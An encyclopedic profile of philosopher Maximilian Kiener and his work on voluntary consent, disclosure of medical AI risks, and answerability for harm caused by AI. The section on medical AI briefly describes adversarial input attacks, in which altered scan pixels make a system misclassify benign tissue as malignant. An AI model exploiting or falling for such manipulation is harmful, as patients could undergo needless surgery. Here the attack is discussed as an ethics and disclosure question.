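# Maximilian Kiener: from the philosophy of consent to the ethics of technology

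## Training in philosophy and law, and the Oxford years to 2023

Maximilian Kiener is a moral and legal philosopher who works on consent, responsibility and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). According to TU Hamburg's *Team Profiles*, he runs Hamburg University of Technology's Institute for Ethics in Technology. He is also affiliated, as a research associate, with Oxford's centre for practical ethics, the Uehiro Institute. His book *Voluntary Consent* (2023) gives an account of when a person's agreement is voluntary enough to count. A second book, *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and related papers concern who has to answer for harm that AI systems cause. Kiener holds that many people are responsible for such harm, including some who did nothing wrong, whereas many philosophers worry that nobody will be.

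### Regensburg and the Oxford doctorate

Kiener took a BA in Philosophy and Public Law at the University of Regensburg in Germany, where he also sat on the board of Young Europe, a politically neutral discussion forum. He then moved to Oxford for the BPhil, a master's degree despite its name, and the DPhil, Oxford's doctorate. The degree titles come from Alliance University's staff list, *Oxford-Alliance Faculty*, which also lists him as the teacher of a course on the ethics of AI and the 2016 winner of an international prize, SOPHIA. TU Hamburg's *Combining technology and ethics* (2023) dates the doctorate to 2019.

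Europaeum's *Maximilian Kiener*, a profile from his doctoral years (the Europaeum is a network of European universities), gives the subject of his thesis as the voluntariness of informed consent to medical procedures, and how such consent makes otherwise impermissible acts permissible. John Hyman, the director of the research project that gave Kiener his first post, described the thesis slightly more broadly in Roots of Responsibility's *New members of the project appointed* (2019), as a dissertation on consent to medical treatment and to participation in drug trials. It is harder to say what counts as undue pressure in a drug trial than in the case of a patient who needs an operation, because a volunteer may get no medical benefit from taking part and may be paid for it.

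Cutting someone open is normally a serious wrong, and in law it can be battery, but the same incision wrongs nobody if the patient has agreed to the operation. Consent that has this effect is called *valid* consent, and Kiener works with three standard conditions for it. The patient must be competent, meaning she has the mental capacities the decision requires. She must have the relevant information about the procedure. And she must decide voluntarily, meaning her decision is sufficiently free from outside control such as coercion, and perhaps also from internal impediments such as addiction. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. For example, a patient who understands an operation but agrees to it because the surgeon has threatened her is competent and informed, but her consent is invalid.

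Voluntariness is hard to define because patients make almost every medical decision under some pressure. A woman who will die of cancer without surgery has, in one sense, no choice, yet hardly anyone would say that her surgeon commits battery. So whether a patient's consent is voluntary does not depend only on how much pressure she is under.

Consent is also an example of a normative power, the ability to change obligations or permissions simply by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is the other standard example. Someone who promises to help a friend move house acquires a duty to help by saying that she will. A man who falls into a canal also gives bystanders a duty to help him, but he isn't exercising a normative power, because he creates the duty by changing the facts, whether or not he wants to. Kiener later asked whether taking responsibility is also a normative power.

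### The papers of 2017 to 2019

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists five papers by Kiener from the years before and around his doctorate, on subjects that at first seem unrelated.

A 2017 paper by Kiener is about moral testimony, or taking a moral belief on somebody else's word. Most people readily believe a chemist about the boiling point of ethanol, but many of them find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a wise friend says so. Defenders of what Kiener calls the Asymmetry Thesis explain this by arguing that moral matters require understanding in a way that non-moral matters do not. Kiener replies that this supposed requirement is not special to morality, and then that it is not a genuine requirement. He thinks that when testimony is troubling, it is often troubling for the same reason in both domains.

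In a 2018 paper, Kiener criticises one explanation of law's normativity, roughly its capacity to give people reasons or obligations. On this explanation, law resembles the rule of driving on the left. Each driver has a reason to keep left because the others do, and keeping right would have worked just as well if everyone had settled on it. Kiener gives two arguments against founding law on such coordination conventions. The first is a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a view for the sake of argument and derives an absurd result from it.

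The paper on duress has the most obvious connection with his later work. It discusses Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army who took part in the mass execution of civilians during the war in the former Yugoslavia. Risacher (2014), in *No Excuse*, quotes what Erdemović told the international tribunal in The Hague: "If I had refused, I would have been killed together with the victims." He pleaded guilty to one count of crimes against humanity and was sentenced to ten years in prison. On appeal, the judges had to decide whether duress could be a complete defence to killing innocent people, leading to acquittal, or could only reduce the sentence. English common law refuses the defence in murder cases. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, argued that international criminal law does not follow the common law on this point. The majority ruled that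 a soldier in Erdemović's position has no complete defence.

In *Duress as a Defence in a Case of Murder*, Kiener (2017) argues for acquittal in specific cases of this sort, starting from two objections to the judgment. The first is that the court cannot achieve the deterrence it wanted without violating a fundamental legal principle. Kant had already pointed out that deterrence is weak here, because a penalty that may come later cannot outweigh the fear of certain death now. The second objection concerns the criminal law as a protecting shield. A court might refuse the defence because criminals could otherwise strip people of the law's protection simply by threatening someone into killing them. Kiener replies that the judgment itself sometimes permits criminals to remove the shield. If so, the shield is a poor reason for convicting Erdemović. He then develops both objections into arguments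 for acquittal and generalises the result.

A defender of the majority could set deterrence aside and argue, as Blackstone did in the eighteenth century, that a man ought to die himself rather than kill an innocent person. This may well be true, but a court can agree that the killing was wrong and still acquit the killer, because an acquittal for duress needs only an excuse. Lawyers distinguish an excuse, which clears the person but leaves the act wrong, from a justification, which makes the act permissible.

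Kiener continued to write about how threats affect a person's moral and legal position. In the duress paper he considers how a threat affects whether a court may punish, and in his doctoral work he considers whether pressure invalidates a patient's consent. PhilPeople also lists a forthcoming article by Kiener on economic duress, in which he examines when commercial pressure makes a contract voidable and when it is only hard bargaining.

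The two remaining papers are short pieces in bioethics journals. In "Truth-Telling and Respect for Autonomy" (2018), Kiener considers what trust demands of the person who receives it. People who trust someone do not spell out every term or monitor every step, but their trust comes with the proviso that the trusted person's actions and motives could be revealed to them without giving them good reason for resentment. He used this proviso again three years later in his account of how physicians may influence patients. "Consent, Threats, and Offers" (2019) discusses the distinction between threats and offers, which every theory of coercion needs. Suppose a doctor tells a man, "If you join my trial, I will treat your back pain." On one common view, this is an offer if the doctor owes him no treatment, and a threat if she owes it anyway.

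### Roots of Responsibility, 2019 to 2021

Kiener held two paid research posts at Oxford after the doctorate. The first was a research fellowship on Roots of Responsibility, a project on moral and legal responsibility based at University College London (UCL), where Hyman is Grote Professor of Philosophy. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, funded the project. The project announced in July 2019 that the post would run for two years from October 2019. Kiener held it as an Extraordinary Junior Research Fellow at The Queen's College, Oxford.

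He appears to have served the full term, since Roots of Responsibility's *New members of the project appointed* (2021) lists Rachel Achs as starting the same kind of fellowship at Queen's in October 2021. The project's current staff page gives Achs's start date as October 2025, but this must be an error, because the last reporting period in the European Commission's record of the project, CORDIS's *The Roots of Responsibility*, ended in September 2023.

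Hyman's team thought philosophers had concentrated too narrowly on free will, and on whether anyone can be responsible if physics determines everything that happens. They proposed to study the human capacities that responsibility involves and the settings in which people hold one another responsible. They also thought lawyers had a more sophisticated literature than philosophers on how responsibility relates to liability and culpability. Roots of Responsibility's *About the project* lists that relationship as one of five strands of research and gives the total budget as €2.1 million. Kiener fitted in easily because his first degree was in public law.

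Much of Kiener's work there was still on consent. He and Karamvir Chadha of Durham University organised a two-part online workshop on the ethics of consent, in December 2020 and March 2021. Kiener also wrote about the informed consent that researchers must obtain for COVID-19 challenge trials, in which they deliberately expose volunteers to the virus.

### From consent to responsibility for AI

In these years Kiener extended the idea of a normative power from consent to AI. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) observes that the best AI systems are often the hardest to control and understand. Some of their processes run too fast for anyone to monitor, and deep neural networks are black boxes, so nobody can explain an individual output by inspecting how the system works. On the usual view, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had some control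 over it and could have foreseen it. If a surgical robot paralyses a patient because of a fault that neither the surgeon nor the engineers could have prevented or predicted, there is a responsibility gap, because nobody seems to meet these conditions even though it seems that somebody should be responsible.

In the 2022 paper, Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that such gaps exist and asks whether people could close them by taking responsibility at will. He has since argued that it is a mistake to describe the problem in terms of gaps. An earlier version of the paper won the CEPE IACAP Best Paper Award in 2021.

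Kiener distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. *Liability* means being open to blame, punishment or a duty to compensate. *Answerability* means owing other people an explanation or justification of one's conduct. Someone who is answerable may also have to apologise, find out how the injured person is doing, or take precautions against the harm recurring. In Kiener's view, blame is fitting only if a person is at fault, which requires that she did something harmful or wrong, or failed to do something required, without justification or excuse. Owing an explanation is a lighter burden and does not require fault. If a patient dies in surgery after the surgeon has done everything correctly, it would be unfair to blame her, but the family can still reasonably expect her to talk to them.

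Kiener's definition of answerability has shifted somewhat. In 2022 he defined it as an obligation to answer and explain. Two years later, in *AI and Responsibility*, he called a person answerable if others can intelligibly ask her to answer for her attitudes and conduct, and added that she is sometimes obliged to do so. The later definition also makes it clearer that she has to give her own reasons for acting as she did. This differs from an eyewitness's report of what happened, or a neurologist's explanation of what caused a surgeon's hand to move.

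### The Leverhulme fellowship and the move to Hamburg

By February 2022 Kiener had his second paid post, a Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship in Philosophy at Oxford, supported by the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The fellowship probably began after his post at Queen's ended in autumn 2021. His 2022 article gives University College, Oxford, as his address, which suggests he held the fellowship there, though biographies of him do not name a college for this period.

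He had several affiliations alongside the fellowship. In a biography for the philosophy podcast Plato's Cave (*Maximilian Kiener*), he described himself as an associate research fellow of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics (now the Uehiro Oxford Institute), and Roots of Responsibility, his former employer. He has kept the Uehiro affiliation since leaving Oxford. TU Hamburg calls him a research associate at the Uehiro institute, while re:publica's speaker profile for its 2026 conference (*Maximilian Kiener*) gives his title as "Associate Research Fellow".

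He was also an associate editor of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, a teaching fellow on the Europaeum's programme for doctoral scholars, and a member of a clinical research ethics committee, Oxford C South Central. The committee work was a practical counterpart to his thesis on consent, since such committees review how researchers propose to obtain it. He also wrote for a wider audience in *The Conversation*, including on whether it is acceptable to manipulate people into getting vaccinated.

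His main project as a Leverhulme fellow was a book on responsibility and AI, then titled *Answering Others*, for the legal publisher Hart. In Roots of Responsibility's *Maximilian Kiener*, he describes its method as a "legal turn". Philosophers often use moral responsibility to judge what the law should be, and Kiener wanted to show that legal responsibility can also guide the study of moral responsibility.

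In 2022 he received an Award of Excellence from the University of Oxford. TU Hamburg says only that the award was for his achievements, whereas the re:publica profile connects it with his research on the ethics of AI. In June 2023 TU Hamburg announced that he had joined as junior professor for Ethics in Technology.

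## Consent: when it is voluntary, and what patients should be told about medical AI

Kiener developed his account of voluntary consent in a series of papers from 2019 onwards, then set it out in full in a book. He calls it Interpersonal Consenter-Consentee Justification (ICCJ), where the consenter is the person who gives consent and the consentee is the person who receives it. In a separate paper from the same years, he asked which risks of medical AI a doctor has to mention for a patient's consent to be informed.

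### Voluntariness as a relation between two people

On some theories, whether consent is voluntary depends on the consenter's mind, for instance on how willing or reluctant she is. On others, it depends on her options, and her consent is suspect if she had no acceptable alternative. Kiener calls these approaches psychological and circumstantial, and rejects both in *Voluntary Consent*. On his own account, ICCJ, consent is voluntary if and only if the recipient obtained it in a way that conforms to certain principles of interpersonal justification. Above all, the recipient must not exert illegitimate control over the decision.

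The philosopher Julian Savulescu, endorsing Kiener's *Voluntary Consent* (2023), says that on Kiener's view consent is voluntary by default. It becomes involuntary only if the person consenting acts on an influence that nobody could justify to her. This explains how a cancer patient can consent voluntarily to the only operation that would save her, since the surgeon did not cause the cancer and is not using it to control her.

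Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, explains interpersonal justification as an adequate answer that a doctor could give if his patient asked why he may obtain her consent in this way. He need not actually give the answer, but it has to rest on the claims that this patient has on him. Conduct that fails this test may still be right on balance. For example, twisting a man's arm may be right if it saves thousands of lives, even though it violates his claim to be left alone.

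For medicine, Kiener proposes three principles:

- **Trusted Partner:** the doctor must act in ways that he could reveal to the patient without giving her good reason for resentment, and must not abuse his greater power.
- **Equal Moral Standing:** he must respect her entitlement to form, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life.
- **Assisted Decision-Making:** he may help her decide, and may even push her to consider the evidence, but he must not illegitimately control what she decides.

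For Kiener, whether consent is voluntary is therefore partly a moral question. Two people could agree about everything a patient felt and every option she had, but still disagree about whether she consented voluntarily because they disagree about what her doctor owed her.

### The frightened organ donor

In *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, Kiener (2020) tests the psychological view on a fictitious family. Sarah is fifteen, has cystic fibrosis and needs parts of both her parents' lungs. Her mother, Debby, is happy to donate. Her father, James, is terrified, but he believes he has a moral obligation to donate, and he agrees.

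Some writers on transplantation think doctors should measure a donor's unwillingness and reject his consent if it exceeds a certain threshold. They reason that a decision so contrary to a person's interests is no longer his own. Kiener replies that James shows self-control by acting on a moral decision despite his fear. The conditions of valid consent exist to protect autonomy, so reluctance that leaves autonomy intact cannot make consent involuntary.

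A defender of the willingness view could say that James is willing after all, because on reflection he does not want fear to determine his decision. Kiener answers that a man who had always put his own health first might go against his values when he saw his daughter suffer. His decision could still be autonomous, even though it would not rest on a settled commitment. Kiener concedes that this argument may not be decisive.

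Mare Knibbe and colleagues offer another explanation, that a frightened parent consents voluntarily because donating expresses who she is as a mother. Kiener agrees that this is enough to make consent voluntary but denies that it is necessary. He imagines a man who feels bound to give a kidney to a daughter he has not seen since her birth. Her family will not allow contact afterwards, and the operation will harm his relationship with his current family. The donation improves none of his relationships, but Kiener counts his consent as voluntary because he is acting on his own convictions.

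Kiener then changes James's situation. James now thinks it acceptable to wait for an organ from a dead donor, but Debby threatens to divorce him and fire him from the family company unless he donates, which would leave him homeless. In one version, the surgeon meets the family, explains the alternative and stresses that James must be free to choose, but the threats continue. James decides that donating is now the best thing for him, and asks the surgeon to go ahead and stop interfering.

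In the other version, only James and the medical team know that he is a suitable donor. Hospital policy allows the team to declare a person incompatible without saying why, and James asks for such a statement, which would end the threats. The surgeon refuses to issue it, and James consents.

Debby makes the same threat in both versions, but Kiener thinks the surgeon may operate only in the first. The writers he discusses accept that surgery on a living donor is permissible only with voluntary consent, so he infers that James's consent in the first version is voluntary. He distinguishes *global* control, which comes from outside the dealings between patient and medical team, from *transactional* control, which arises within them. He holds that only transactional control makes consent involuntary, and that a team can exert it simply by keeping a patient in a predicament it could easily release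 him from.

The inference works only if the surgeon in the first version does not wrong James. Someone might instead say that James's consent is invalid and the surgeon is choosing the lesser of two evils.

### Coercion by a third party

*Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion* (Kiener 2021) examines this reply using a case from the philosopher Joseph Millum. A man threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to a tattooist and asks him to tattoo her, and he has no other way to stop the threat. Two widely held principles conflict here. If coercion always invalidates consent, her consent is invalid. But if nobody may tattoo her without valid consent, and the tattooist acts permissibly, her consent must be valid.

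Millum keeps the principle about coercion and holds that the tattooist may act on invalid consent if he and the woman reach a reasonable joint decision. Kiener objects that such a decision already has the essential features of valid consent. She requests the tattoo, the tattooist does not control her choice, and her request releases him from his duty not to touch her. Kiener also denies that the tattooist is choosing a lesser evil, since the woman could not justifiably resent him or demand an apology. If the tattoo were justified as the smaller harm, he could tattoo her against her will whenever the beating would be worse.

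So Kiener revises the principle about coercion. Coercion invalidates consent if the recipient *obtains* the consent by coercion, but not if coercion merely *motivates* it. A recipient obtains consent by coercion if he makes the threat or helps to make it, if he exploits it, or if he denies the person consenting another way out that would impose no unreasonable burden on anyone. He exploits the threat if, for instance, he charges the woman five times the usual price for the tattoo. In that case only her consent to the price is invalid, because she would have agreed to the tattoo anyway. Consent can be invalid even if the recipient doesn't know about the coercion. For example, if a surgeon should have noticed that an uncle was coercing a kidney donor but didn't, and so failed to offer her confidential help, her consent is invalid.

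This view has more difficulty with a case in which the two people never meet. A man receives a stranger's online banking password in the post, with a video of her writing it down at gunpoint. She has already escaped, and he cannot contact her. Her permission to log on is plainly invalid, but he has not yet done anything to her. Kiener answers that the man wrongs her by logging on, since he could have spared her by doing nothing, and that this wrong invalidates her consent at the same moment. He compares this to King Midas's food, which became inedible because it became gold, although both happened at once.

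Kiener accepts the odd consequence that the woman's consent is either valid or indeterminate until the man logs on. This is a drawback, because people need to know whether they have valid consent before they act on it. For readers who dislike this consequence, he offers a hybrid view in which coerced consent starts out invalid but the recipient can make it valid by acting properly.

Other philosophers have since proposed different solutions. In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) argue that consent under third-party coercion can be partially but not fully valid. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) addresses the puzzle using the idea that people consent to one thing rather than another.

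### Nudges, payments and contracts

A nudge influences people through biases and mental shortcuts, without threats or arguments. For example, patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90% chance of success than when told it has a 10% chance of failure. Writers on public policy commonly hold that a permissible nudge must be transparent, easy to resist and compatible with rational thought. Kiener argues that these conditions do not settle whether a patient's consent is valid.

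One of Kiener's cases is Betty, who has early cervical cancer but does not believe it, partly because she is racist and her doctor is black. The team knows that she trusts white men from her religious community, so it sends a white male nurse from that community to tell her to take the evidence seriously. She does, realises her mistake and agrees to surgery because of the evidence. The nudge violates all three conditions, but Kiener thinks Betty still decides for herself.

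In his other case, Alan says publicly that people ought to volunteer for medical research but has never done so. An investigator with a grudge surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan is an experienced interviewee who sees what is happening and could easily dodge the question, but he agrees. All three conditions hold, yet Kiener considers the consent invalid because the investigator trapped Alan for his own ends.

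Kiener calls these cases far from ordinary and does not treat them as decisive. The verdict on Betty is the more doubtful one, because it requires that she would have no good reason to feel resentful if she learned how the team had picked her nurse. Some patients would surely think they had good reason.

Payment for joining a clinical trial raises the question of whether an offer can invalidate consent. Millum and Michael Garnett hold that a proposal undermines consent only if it threatens to violate someone's rights or to withhold something owed to him. Kiener disagrees in *Consent, Threats, and Offers* (2019). He imagines a man whom the police are already investigating for a drug crime. A clinical researcher offers to destroy the evidence if the man enrols in a trial. This is a genuine offer, because declining it leaves the man no worse off than if the researcher had never appeared. Kiener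 still considers the man's consent invalid, since the researcher is misusing his power and has no reasonable grounds for linking the drug case to the trial.

Kiener thinks consent can be voluntary even when an offer is hard to refuse. A woman struggling with her mortgage, for example, can voluntarily sell her sofa to a buyer who offers a million pounds. On this reasoning, a large fee does not by itself invalidate a trial volunteer's consent.

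Contracts need separate treatment because a buyer does not owe a seller what a doctor owes a patient. Kiener suggests that the principles of interpersonal justification may be different for parties to a contract than for doctors and patients. His forthcoming article on economic duress addresses this question in contract law.

### Three risks of medical AI

Kiener's paper on disclosing the risks of black-box AI in medicine appeared online in 2020, and its account of the technology is now dated. He cited a Google network with 23 million parameters to show how complex these systems were, and he wrote that AI outperformed trained professionals in some areas of medicine, or soon would. His argument concerns how even the best system can fail.

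Kiener applies the usual test for disclosure, which considers how bad the harm would be (the *nature* of the risk) and its *likelihood*. Both matter from the point of view of a reasonable person and of the individual patient. A concert pianist, for instance, has special reason to worry about slight paralysis in his hands. Since the British case of *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), scholars have held that even a risk well below 1% can require disclosure if a reasonable person would consider it material to the decision. A doctor who does not disclose such a risk may invalidate the patient's consent. Where a treatment needs no formal consent, as with prescribing a drug, the doctor may still breach a general duty to warn.

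In an input attack, someone alters the data that a medical AI system receives without altering the system itself. By changing pixels in a scan, in a way no human eye would notice, an attacker could make the system classify benign tissue as malignant with more than 99% confidence. The patient might then undergo needless surgery. Several American courts have held that doctors need to disclose only risks *inherent* in a procedure, meaning inseparable from it, and a crime by an outsider does not look inherent. Kiener replies that these attacks exploit the normal working of the system, with no bug to fix and no mistake by the doctor, so every procedure that relies on such AI carries the risk. He adds that a patient choosing between treatments with and without AI needs to hear about the risks as well as the benefits.

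Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, names Kiener as a proponent of this argument from risk and rejects it. He thinks the main danger of input attacks is insurance fraud, not injury to patients, and he cites research in which simple detectors spotted them very reliably. He also notes that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has already shut down operating theatres. Kiener could answer that the risk of ransomware is not inherent in any particular procedure. But Kiener gives little evidence that input attacks are likely. He cites attacks on hospital computers in general, and a 600% rise in some traditional kinds of cyber-attack during the pandemic, but no actual input attack on a patient. He returned to the subject in a 2024 chapter, "Cyber-Risks and Medical Ethics".

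**Systematic bias.** An AI system may be biased because its training data contain too few people from some groups, or because the data record prejudiced decisions. For example, older women often have atypical heart attack symptoms, and doctors may wrongly discount the diagnosis. A system trained on those doctors' records may fail to recommend the right test. The objection to disclosure is that doctors are also biased and don't have to tell patients so.

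Kiener gives two replies. The first is that patients know people are prejudiced but tend to think machines are not, so saying nothing about AI encourages a false belief. The second is that responsibility shifts. If a doctor's own prejudice harms a patient, she can complain that he did something wrong. But if biased AI harms her even though the doctor met every professional standard, the harm counts as a risk of the procedure. She gave up that complaint by consenting, so she ought to know about the risk beforehand.

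Hatherley calls this a double standard. He argues that experts often trust their own judgement over an algorithm's, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own prejudices than on a biased output. This casts doubt on the claim that biased AI is more dangerous than biased doctors. However, Kiener's point about false beliefs would hold even if the two were equally dangerous. Hatherley's more serious worry is that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to avoid accountability for systems that they should have improved or never used. Kiener's argument about responsibility partly supports this worry, since on his account consent transfers a risk from the doctor to the patient.

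**Mismatch.** Rich Caruana and colleagues studied systems that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The AI rated patients with asthma as *less* at risk than others. The correlation was real, but it existed because asthmatics normally received treatment that lowered their risk. If doctors sent an asthmatic home because of the prediction, the patient would not get that treatment and could die. The researchers found the error in a model whose workings they could inspect, but doctors using a black-box system may never notice such an error.

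One objection is that a mismatch is only a *meta-risk*, a risk that the risk estimate is wrong, and doctors do not normally warn patients that the studies behind their advice may be flawed. Kiener accepts this rule but makes an exception for AI. He thinks doctors should tell patients when an estimate is personalised, because people too easily assume that general risks apply to somebody else. To give a balanced explanation, doctors must then also describe the main way personalised estimates go wrong. They should admit greater uncertainty in a pandemic, when the ordinary care on which the system's estimates depend may not be available. If AI came to set drug doses or guide surgery on the same assumptions about care, a mismatch would be an inherent risk of the treatment.

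Hatherley proposes making the systems safer. Hospitals can test them "silently" before clinical use, monitor them afterwards, restrict them to a narrow role, or decide not to use them. Disclosure would then be necessary less often, but Kiener's test would still apply to any risk that remains.

The two philosophers also have different systems in mind. Hatherley defends his conclusion only for tools that support a clinician's decision and stop learning once in use. Kiener requires disclosure only in certain circumstances, and considers the risk of attack most significant where a patient's health depends critically on AI, as in surgery.

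### When patients need not be told

Opponents of disclosure compare AI decision support with the other influences on a doctor's judgement, which doctors do not list for patients. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends removing a man's prostate and explains the operation carefully, but does not mention that her advice came from an AI system's analysis. Cohen likens such systems to vaguely remembered lectures, journal articles and a doctor's last thirty patients, and Hatherley adopts the comparison. It is weaker for the risks Kiener describes, because patients already know that a doctor's memory is fallible but may know nothing about how AI fails.

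Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, argue that what patients must be told, and whether they must consent, depends on the AI's role. They see no general duty to mention a tool that merely advises a doctor, such as a monitor that measures the depth of anaesthesia. If the AI itself sets the dose, they think the patient must consent to its use. They also require consent if AI predicts a future heart-rhythm disorder from a normal electrocardiogram, because the doctor cannot check the prediction and the patient may have to take blood thinners for life. Data protection law may separately require consent before a hospital sends records to an outside company. They add that patients should perhaps be warned when a hospital is *not* using AI that would improve their care.

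Kiener's test would often give the same results, since a system that acts by itself can do serious harm directly. The approaches differ when a tool that only gives advice has a serious hidden bias. Shaw and colleagues would generally let the doctor decide whether to mention the tool, whereas Kiener could require her to disclose the risk.

Whether doctors must tell patients about their use of AI was still an open question in 2025. Hatherley describes a duty to disclose as the received view among ethicists. But *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) contrasts the general importance of informed consent with everyday practice, in which doctors do not usually discuss older decision aids, such as automatic ECG readers, with patients.

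## Responsibility for harm caused by AI: from taking responsibility to strict answerability

A patient who consents to an operation gives up the right to complain if one of its inherent risks occurs. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, philosophers who write about autonomous weapons, think a military commander can do something similar by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever her robots do. Kiener criticised their proposal in his 2022 paper on responsibility gaps and offered his own account of taking responsibility. He now argues that the people who build and use AI are usually responsible for the harm it causes, whether or not they accept responsibility.

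### Taking responsibility by declaration

Suppose a military robot shoots people who are clearly surrendering. Champagne and Tonkens think that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for what a truly autonomous machine does, and that holding the machine responsible is meaningless. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high rank agrees beforehand to accept blame and punishment for anything the robots do. Nobody who refuses may have the post. They point out that people already take on duties by accepting a role, as a new lecturer takes on teaching.

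Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, for instance because she gave the robots inadequate rules of engagement, others can blame her regardless of what she agreed to. If she was not at fault, her agreement cannot make blame fitting, just as saying that you deserve hatred does not make it fitting to hate you. Punishment raises the same problem, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender.

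Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to strict liability, under which a court can convict someone without proof of fault. Kiener answers that strict liability offences are usually minor, carry little stigma and place the burdens of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it. None of this is true of a commander whose robots kill innocent people. She chooses to accept liability, but only once, when she takes the post, and she cannot foresee what the robots will do. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer to her, but she could then decline, and the responsibility gap would remain.

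Both objections concern blame and punishment. They do not apply to a government that promises in advance to compensate victims, because it can pay them without implying that anyone did wrong.

Kiener proposes instead that people take on answerability, the lighter burden of owing others an explanation, which they can do even after the harm has happened. He argues for this by analogy with promising. The philosopher David Owens holds that the power to promise exists because it serves people's interest in having authority over what others must do. If a friend promises to help a woman move house, she can insist on his help or release him. This control is valuable to her, and her friend also has an interest in being able to give it to her.

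Kiener thinks injured people have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, beyond their interest in hearing one. If somebody owes them an explanation, their injury is more than a misfortune for an insurance company to handle. They also get a say in what happens next, because they can demand the explanation or waive it. Where AI leaves a responsibility gap, nobody owes them anything. Their interest can then be served only if people have the power to make themselves answerable, so Kiener concludes that people have this power, as they have the power to promise.

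In this argument, Kiener infers a power's existence from its usefulness, and readers who reject that inference for promising will reject it here too. He therefore adds an argument from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that correct moral principles are those no one could reasonably reject. He claims that no one could reasonably reject a principle allowing people to make themselves answerable, because it helps the injured without exposing anyone to undeserved blame.

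Only people involved in developing or using the system have the power to take responsibility for the harm it causes. A stranger who claimed responsibility for a crash could not explain it, and the victims might feel insulted. Among those involved, the declaration is worth most from someone who was close to the harm in time or space or who made an especially important contribution. The first is often the user, and the second may be the engineer.

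Kiener thinks the declaration matters even though victims' needs may sometimes create a general duty to help them. He doubts that needs can create a duty to apologise, because a genuine apology admits responsibility and is not merely a kind thing to say. Needs also do not usually give the victim a right against a particular person.

Kiener admits that his proposal may close the gap only in part. It does not address liability, and it relies on people volunteering. He thinks they often have good reasons to volunteer, including generosity and the value of their relationships with others, and sometimes a duty, when the harm is severe and nobody else could respond meaningfully. But nothing guarantees that they will. Nyholm (2025) notes asymmetries in people's incentives concerning praise and blame for what AI does, and these could work against Kiener's scheme. A company's lawyers, for example,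 might advise its engineers to say nothing. Kiener suggests making prospective answerability a condition of certain jobs, which he considers fairer than making liability a condition.

Other philosophers have applied the idea to medicine. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, so he defers to it and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. Drawing partly on Kiener, they argue that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should each voluntarily take on some responsibility, even though none of them is strictly to blame. They want to avoid placing all the responsibility on one person, whereas Kiener saw an advantage in a single volunteer, because victims then know whom to ask.

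### The driver who did nothing wrong

In a talk in May 2022, two months before the paper came out, Kiener argued that a person can be morally responsible for an accident without any fault, according to Kent Ethics Seminars' *The Scope of Moral Responsibility* (2022). This view casts doubt on responsibility gaps.

Kiener's example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe *agent-regret*, the special sorrow people feel about harm they themselves caused. Many philosophers think the driver is not morally responsible, since he could neither foresee nor prevent the accident and did nothing else wrong.

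In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener uses the case to set up the Lorry Driver Paradox, which consists of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. His other papers suggest that the claims conflict roughly as follows. The driver was not at fault, and people are not responsible for what happens through no fault of theirs. Yet he seems to owe the child's parents the kind of answer that only a responsible person owes. To resolve the paradox, Kiener argues that the driver is responsible despite not being at fault, because he is *strictly* answerable.

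Kiener gives a sufficient condition for this kind of responsibility, with two clauses:

- **Causation:** the person caused the harm.
- **Obligation:** the person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The driver meets both, since everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. He remains answerable even if he fulfilled that obligation perfectly and was simply unlucky. His answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed." Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents this answer even if they already know that he drove carefully, because they are entitled to hear it from him. Under strict answerability, the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took due care, whereas such evidence makes no difference to strict liability.

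Kiener defends this condition by extending an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. Gardner held that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, if a father had reason to take his children to the beach today but didn't, he now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to make it up to them or apologise.

The lorry driver is a harder case, because he took all the care he should have. Kiener replies that the driver still failed in another sense, since he took precautions to prevent collisions and a collision happened. To find the next best thing, Kiener considers what the driver must not do. If the driver called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would show callous disregard for the family and injure them further, which Kiener calls *expressive harm*. By answering to the parents, the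 driver acknowledges that they have a claim on him and assures them that he respects the child's rights. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes them, though he says the argument is not conclusive.

David Enoch offers a rival explanation, on which the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but ought to *take* responsibility. Kiener had made a similar argument in 2022, inferring a duty to take responsibility from the claim that it can be wrong to walk away from people one has harmed. The driver's callousness therefore does not settle whether he was answerable from the start or ought to make himself answerable. Kiener's account of strict answerability is simpler in one respect, because it allows the parents to demand an answer before the driver has taken responsibility.

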